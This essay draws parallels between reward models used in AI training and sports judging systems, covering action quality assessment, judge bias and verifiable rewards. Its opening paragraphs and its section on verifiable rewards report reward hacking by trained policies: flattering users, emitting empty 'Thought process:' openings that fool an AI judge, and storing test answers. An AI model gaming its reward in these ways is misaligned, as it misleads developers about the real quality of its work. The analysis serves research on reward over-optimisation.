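Policies have already learned to raise their scores from rubric judges without improving their answers. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, found that their policy began opening its answers with compliments to the user and describing them as thorough. They studied the highest-scoring answers, wrote a new criterion against these habits and trained again. They also made failure on a critical criterion cancel the credit earned on others.

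*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a more extreme case. An AI judge had only one criterion to check, whether an answer matched a reference solution. During training, the policy's answers shrank to openings such as "Thought process:" with no solution, because the judge often marked these as correct. A boxing judge might miss a punch but would be unlikely to score one that nobody threw. In later tests, some AI judges accepted such empty openings more than half the time.

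This is an example of reward over-optimisation, in which more training against an imperfect reward raises the score but makes the outputs worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large reward model stand in for true human preferences. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised against those. When they generated n answers and kept the one that the smaller model scored highest, the true reward followed

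true reward = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's usual ones, and it grows as n increases. α reflects how useful the learned reward is at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors outweigh that usefulness. The true reward peaks at d = α / (2β) and then falls, while the learned reward keeps rising. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, this peak occurs when the developer picks the best of about 150 answers.

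This is why a policy is more likely than an athlete to exploit a flaw in a scoring code. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that earns full marks for worthless content. A coach who tried 20 different programmes would have a 0.2% chance of finding something that rare. A training run that samples 16 answers to each of 20,000 questions would produce it about 32 times. Training would make the trick more likely each time, so it would soon appear far more often. Unlike a policy, an athlete is also slowed down by needing months or years to learn a new jump, may be injured in the attempt, and has to perform it in front of an audience that can boo.

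Sports can therefore revise their codes slowly. Gymnastics publishes a new one every four years. Skating updates its guidance each season, but for more than a decade it let programmes like Zagitova's, with every jump in the second half, earn the bonus for late jumps on all of them. A policy could exploit a similar weakness thousands of times in an afternoon, and the developer might see only a rising reward.

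Some developers now revise the rubric during training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues had a language model compare the current policy's answers with those of an earlier version and write new criteria from the differences. This improved results by up to 8% over a fixed rubric. The method can catch a new habit soon after it appears, but only if the model writing the criteria identifies the habit as a fault. A model that favours a confident tone may add a criterion that rewards it.

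Human experts are too slow to review every answer, but a sample is enough because exploits are concentrated among the answers with the highest rewards. A developer can pause training at intervals and ask experts to read a random sample of those answers without seeing the rubric or the scores. If an exploit appears in 5% of the top answers, an expert who reads 50 of them has a 92% chance of seeing it at least once.

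## Models trained on judges' scores and machines that measure

Skating and gymnastics have detailed scoring codes but still rely on people to decide how well an athlete performed. Computer vision researchers have tried to automate this judgment in two ways. Some train models to predict the marks judges would give, which is the closest thing in sport to training a reward model. Others build systems that measure the athlete's body and apply the rules to the measurements.

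### How a model learns to score a dive

Predicting judges' marks from video is called action quality assessment. *A Decade of Action Quality Assessment* (Yin, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 papers on it, covering surgery and physiotherapy as well as sport. Diving is a common test because a dive is short and its marks are public. The widely used MTL-AQA dataset contains 1,412 dives from 16 events, with the marks of all seven judges.

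Tang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-aware Score Distribution Learning for Action Quality Assessment*, train a model on these dives in four steps:

1. They cut each clip of 103 frames into ten overlapping segments.
2. A network that has already learned to recognise human actions turns each segment into 1,024 numbers, called features, which summarise what is visible and how it moves.
3. Further layers combine the features of the ten segments into a predicted score.
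4. A loss function measures how far the prediction is from the judges' score, and training adjusts the network to reduce it.

A reward model works the same way, but uses a language model to score answers instead of a video network to score dives.

Researchers then test the model on dives it has not seen, 353 of them in this case. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the model's ranking of the dives with the judges':

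ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

ρ is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. If a model ranks five dives correctly except for swapping two neighbours, ρ is 0.9.

### Which score to learn

Tang and colleagues describe a dive with a difficulty of 3.8 and marks of 8.0, 8.5, 8.5, 9.0, 9.0, 9.0 and 9.0. The rules drop the two highest and two lowest marks, add up the other three to get 26.5, and multiply by the difficulty to get 100.7. A developer could train a model on any of these numbers. The final score combines the dive's difficulty with the diver's execution, so a model can predict much of it just by recognising the dive. The 26.5 reflects execution alone, but only the seven separate marks show how much the judges disagreed.

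Ordinary regression treats the target as exact. Score-distribution learning replaces it with a bell curve centred on the judges' score s, which gives each possible score c a weight proportional to

e^(−(c − s)² / (2σ²))

Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives a target probability p(c) for each score. The model outputs its own probability q(c) for each score, and the loss is

loss = sum over all scores of p(c) × ln(p(c) / q(c))

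This is zero when the two distributions match. The model can therefore assign some probability to scores near the official one without a large penalty. It predicts the score to which it assigns the highest probability.

In the basic version of the method, the researchers choose the width σ themselves and, despite the method's name, don't adjust it for how much the judges disagreed about a dive. *Auto-Encoding Score Distribution Regression for Action Quality Assessment* (2021) objects that such models do not measure the uncertainty in the data. A second version of the method learns from the spread of the judges' marks. It sorts the seven marks from lowest to highest, trains a separate branch of the network on each position, and then applies the diving rules to the seven predictions.

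| What the model learns from | Rank correlation with final scores |
|---|---|
| Final score as one number | 0.891 |
| Final score as a distribution | 0.907 |
| Sum of the middle three marks, with the difficulty supplied | 0.923 |
| Seven sorted marks, with the difficulty supplied | 0.927 |

Replacing the summed marks with seven separate ones added only 0.004, which could be chance with 353 test dives. Supplying the difficulty helped more.

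Sorting the marks also discards the judges' identities. The top branch learns the highest mark for each dive, whoever gave it, so the marks of a judge who favours compatriots may go to one branch for one dive and another for the next. The model therefore cannot estimate that judge's severity or bias and subtract it.

Zhou, Huang and Ling (2022), in *Uncertainty-Driven Action Quality Assessment*, give less weight in training to dives whose scores the model estimates to be uncertain. This should reduce the influence of erratic scores. But if the whole panel gives a champion the same undeserved bonus, the judges still agree, so nothing identifies that score as uncertain.

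Few datasets show why a performance lost points. The figure skating videos used in *MLCR* (2026), for example, come only with totals for the elements and the components. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *FineSkiing* that existing datasets lack labels for individual deductions. A model trained on totals has to infer which visible features lower the score, and it may infer the wrong ones.

### How well the models do

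*X-AQA* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialised diving models now reach correlations of about 0.96 with judges' scores. The paper's general model, trained on 40,163 examples from sport, fitness, rehabilitation and other skills, reached 0.89 on the same dives. On rehabilitation exercises and surgical tasks from datasets it had not trained on, its correlation was only 0.24. Three commercial models without this training scored between 0.19 and 0.32 on those tasks. A model can therefore learn to predict diving judges' scores very well without learning to judge movement in general.

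Models with no special training do much worse on diving. In *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?*, Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues (2026) asked general models to predict a dive's average execution mark. The predictions had correlations of between 0.06 and 0.26 with the actual marks. The models also tended to call exercises correct whatever the video showed. These correlations are lower than 0.96 partly because the tasks differ. The specialised models usually predict final scores, which include difficulty.

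### Whether the models inherit bias

Yin and colleagues argue that models trained on biased marks will be biased too. They suggest that judges, who must mark quickly and usually without replays, give too much weight to the end of a performance, and that models learn to do the same. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether these models' scores are biased by athletes' nationality, reputation, running order or venue.

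How much of each bias a model could learn depends on what the video shows. A diver's swimsuit may carry a flag, but the model would learn only a small part of the compatriot effect from it. In the earlier example of a panel of five, a judge who added half a standard deviation for a compatriot raised the trimmed mean by about 0.10. If a country's divers have a compatriot on the panel 40% of the time, the model would learn a bonus of 0.04 for their flag. A bonus for reputation comes from the whole panel, so the model could learn all of it if it can recognise the athlete. A bias from running order is harder to learn because a short clip rarely shows the order.

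Venue may be a bigger problem than any of these. Each event has its own pool and its own panel, so a model could learn to score dives higher in front of a certain blue wall because the panel there was lenient. *Action Quality Assessment With Ignoring Scene Context* (2021) found that scoring models do pick up irrelevant scenery. Its remedy includes training on videos with the diver masked out, so that the model learns not to score the background. But removing everything except the athlete would go too far, because the splash matters in diving. *FineCausal* (2025) criticises methods that discard useful background.

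The most direct leak is the score itself, which broadcasts often show on screen. Ding and colleagues and Monte e Freitas and colleagues both masked the scoreboards in their skating videos so that models couldn't read them. Reward models have subtler versions of this problem. *CARMO* (2024) gives the example of bullet points in legal answers, which may correlate with high rewards in the training data without making an answer more correct.

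### Why a high correlation is not enough

The usual test compares a model's scores with the judges' scores, so it can't reveal a bias the model inherited from them. Suppose the quality of performances has a standard deviation of 1, and judges add 0.5 for the half of the athletes who are famous. A perfectly fair model would have a correlation of about 0.97 with the judges' scores, but a model that copied the bonus exactly would have a correlation of 1, so the test would rank the biased model higher.

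Rank correlation also misses differences in severity, as it did for the AI essay markers. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (2026) compared 16 AI models that rated physical errors in videos. The strict half and the lenient half had almost the same average correlation with human ratings. Researchers often also report how far a model's scores are from the judges' scores, as *MoAKE* (2026) does. This would reveal a difference in severity, but it still uses the judges' scores as the reference.

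A correlation over all test items is also a poor measure of accuracy on the extreme ones, which matter most when a policy searches for the highest reward. When Tang and colleagues tested their model on a failed dive that the judges had given zero, it predicted a far higher score, partly because its training data included few such dives. *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a study of AI judges that select images, similarly warns that a judge can rank images plausibly and still choose a poor one.

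### A feasible audit

Researchers could measure how easily these models learn bias by adding a known bias to the training data. They would add half a point to the training marks of every diver from one team, train a second model on the altered marks, and compare the two models' scores for that team's other dives. If the second model scores those dives 0.4 points higher, it has learned four-fifths of the added bias. This test doesn't require an estimate of what any dive deserved, and it takes little compute, since Tang and colleagues trained their model on two consumer graphics cards.

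Researchers could look for biases already in the marks by editing the test videos. They could change the flag on a swimsuit, replace a famous diver's face or swap the background for another pool, then compare the model's scores before and after. Any edit may change the scores a little, so they should also make edits that ought not to matter, such as replacing one unknown face with another. With 353 dives and a standard deviation of 0.3 points in the changes, the average change has a standard error of 0.016 points, so an effect of 0.05 points would be easy to detect.

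Testing for an order effect would require scores from outside the panel. The International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) requires technical committees to review judges' scores after a competition, under its *Appendix to the Code of Points 2025-2028*. If FIG released the reviewers' own scores, researchers could check whether a model's errors depend on starting position. However, reviewers may share some of the judges' biases, and Heiniger and Mercier had too few such scores to use them in their study of national bias.

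Diving marks are easier to obtain. *Maximizing Diver Score by Examining Discrepancies in Diver Competency and Judges' Marks* (McGee, 2025) lists several websites that publish them, including one with every judge's mark at meets across the United States. McGee's data, about 38,000 records of school diving, include neither the judges' affiliations nor the running order, so an audit would have to add these from other sources and match the marks to video.

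### Machines that measure the body

Gymnastics has a system that measures movement instead of predicting a panel's score. Fujitsu's *Judging Support System Co-development with FIG* dates the project to 2017 and the system's first official use to the 2019 World Championships. The system originally used lasers, but according to R&D World (2024) it now uses four to eight cameras around each apparatus to build a three-dimensional model of the gymnast. The software locates the joints, breaks the routine into basic motions and, as FIG explains, recognises each element as a combination of those motions. It can also measure, for example, how far a gymnast's hips are bent, which helps distinguish a straight body position from a piked one.

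FIG has always planned more automation than it has used. *FIG to implement Fujitsu's Judging Support System*, an early announcement, described a plan to automate judges' scores from 2020. By 2023 the system covered every apparatus, but judges used it to double-check their own decisions. Before the 2025 World Championships, FIG planned to expand its use by the judges who mark difficulty, and to finish testing a real-time version for competitions in 2026. The federation is now called World Gymnastics. Its president, Morinari Watanabe, hopes to introduce AI judging to reduce errors, possibly at the 2028 Olympics, according to Life.ru's *Международная федерация гимнастики хочет заменить судей на ИИ* (2026) ("International gymnastics federation wants to replace judges with AI").

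There is little published evidence of the system's accuracy. *AI system measures performances in Olympic-level gymnastics competitions* reports that it can evaluate roughly 2,000 poses and moves with 90% accuracy compared with human judges. If that figure applies to single elements and the errors are independent, the system would get all eight elements of a men's routine right only 43% of the time. The figure measures agreement with judges, so some of the 10% counted as errors may be the judges' mistakes. *Computerised gymnastics judging scoring system implementation*, an interview study, found very little research evaluating the system.

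Measurement can also change the standard that athletes face. After the 2026 World Championships in Rotterdam, the coach and blogger Rick McCharles wrote in *Worlds 2026 Rotterdam Fujitsu Judging Support System Webinar Summary* (2026) that the software cannot analyse curved body lines. He supports the system, but assumed that it had led to stricter decisions on straight and piked positions, and that some gymnasts had lost credit they had received weeks earlier. If that assumption is right, the software may have applied the rule consistently but still been unfair to gymnasts who had prepared for more lenient judges. In *A Cautionary Look at the Fujitsu Judging Support System* (2026), McCharles reports that the judging expert Hardy Fink has sent the federation a list of concerns and suggested improvements.

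Skating is at an earlier stage. The ISU's *Balancing Tradition and Innovation* (2026) describes two years of work with cameras and machine learning, and says the resulting tools will support judges in the 2026/27 season. The ISU may later make them part of the formal scoring. The announcement gives no accuracy figures and does not specify what the tools will measure. Cameras are well suited to checking a jump's height or whether the skater completed the rotation, but less suited to deciding whether the jump matched the music, and choreography and expression still need a human mark.

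For some qualities, good judges already come close to the measurements. McGee cites a study that used video to measure divers' splash, angle of entry and distance from the board. Trained judges' scores agreed closely with these measurements, and using the measurements alone would have changed the standings meaningfully only once. Untrained judges were unreliable. A measuring system may therefore add little accuracy in an ordinary, well-judged diving contest, and may be most useful where judges have a poor view or a reason to be partial.

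### Rewards a computer can check

AI developers have the same choice between imitating experts and measuring results. For some tasks they can replace the reward model with a program that checks a fact, such as whether code passes its tests. They call this a verifiable reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1-Zero model this way, rewarding correct answers and use of the required format.

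An automated test gives the same result regardless of the author's fame, a confident tone, or the time of day. But the developer still decides what to test and what counts as passing, just as the gymnastics federation decides how much a hip may bend before a straight position becomes a pike. If a test checks a sorting program on only three lists, a policy can earn full marks by storing the three answers.

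Most expert work is only partly checkable:

| Task | What a program can check | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Writing software | Whether it passes tests, and how fast it runs | Whether colleagues can understand and maintain it |
| Mathematics | The final answer, or a proof in a formal language | Whether the explanation is clear |
| Legal memo | Whether cited cases exist and quotations match | Whether the argument is persuasive |
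| Medical advice | Whether a dose is within the approved range | Whether the treatment suits this patient |
| Advertising copy | Length, required wording, banned claims | Whether it is memorable or in good taste |

When ratings cannot be checked, the choice of expert can matter a great deal. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) found that experts' ratings of published research depended more on the expert than on the paper. The biases it tested, including gender and affiliation biases, explained little of the variation in ratings. This is reassuring about individual ratings but less so about training. A bonus of half a standard deviation for one item in twenty explains only about 1% of the variation, but a policy could learn to earn that bonus every time.

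### What is lost when only measurable qualities count

Suppose an answer's value is the sum of two independent, equally important qualities, such as correctness and clarity, but a program can measure only correctness. A developer generates 16 answers and keeps the best. The table shows the average gain over a random answer, in standard deviations of one quality.

| How the developer chooses | Gain in correctness | Gain in clarity | Total gain |
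|---|---|---|---|
| Exact measurement of correctness | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |
| One expert's noisy overall judgment | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.77 |
| Average of four such experts | 1.12 | 1.12 | 2.23 |

The expert in this example is very unreliable, with random errors as large as the real differences in overall value. Even so, that expert's judgment is as useful as a perfect measurement of half of what matters, and the average of four such experts' judgments is more useful. This comparison assumes that the experts' errors are independent. A shared bias would make the measurement more attractive.

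Measurement does worse if correctness and clarity conflict. With a correlation of −0.5, choosing by correctness alone raises correctness by 1.77 but lowers clarity by 0.88, which cancels half the gain. Training a policy can make this loss larger, as it can with rubrics.

A developer can have a program check the facts and experts judge everything else. Experts should judge clarity without knowing whether the code passed its tests, to avoid a halo effect. The developer must still decide how much clarity is worth compared with correctness when combining the two rewards. A cap like the one for essential rubric criteria can handle serious failures, such as a dangerous dose or an invented case.
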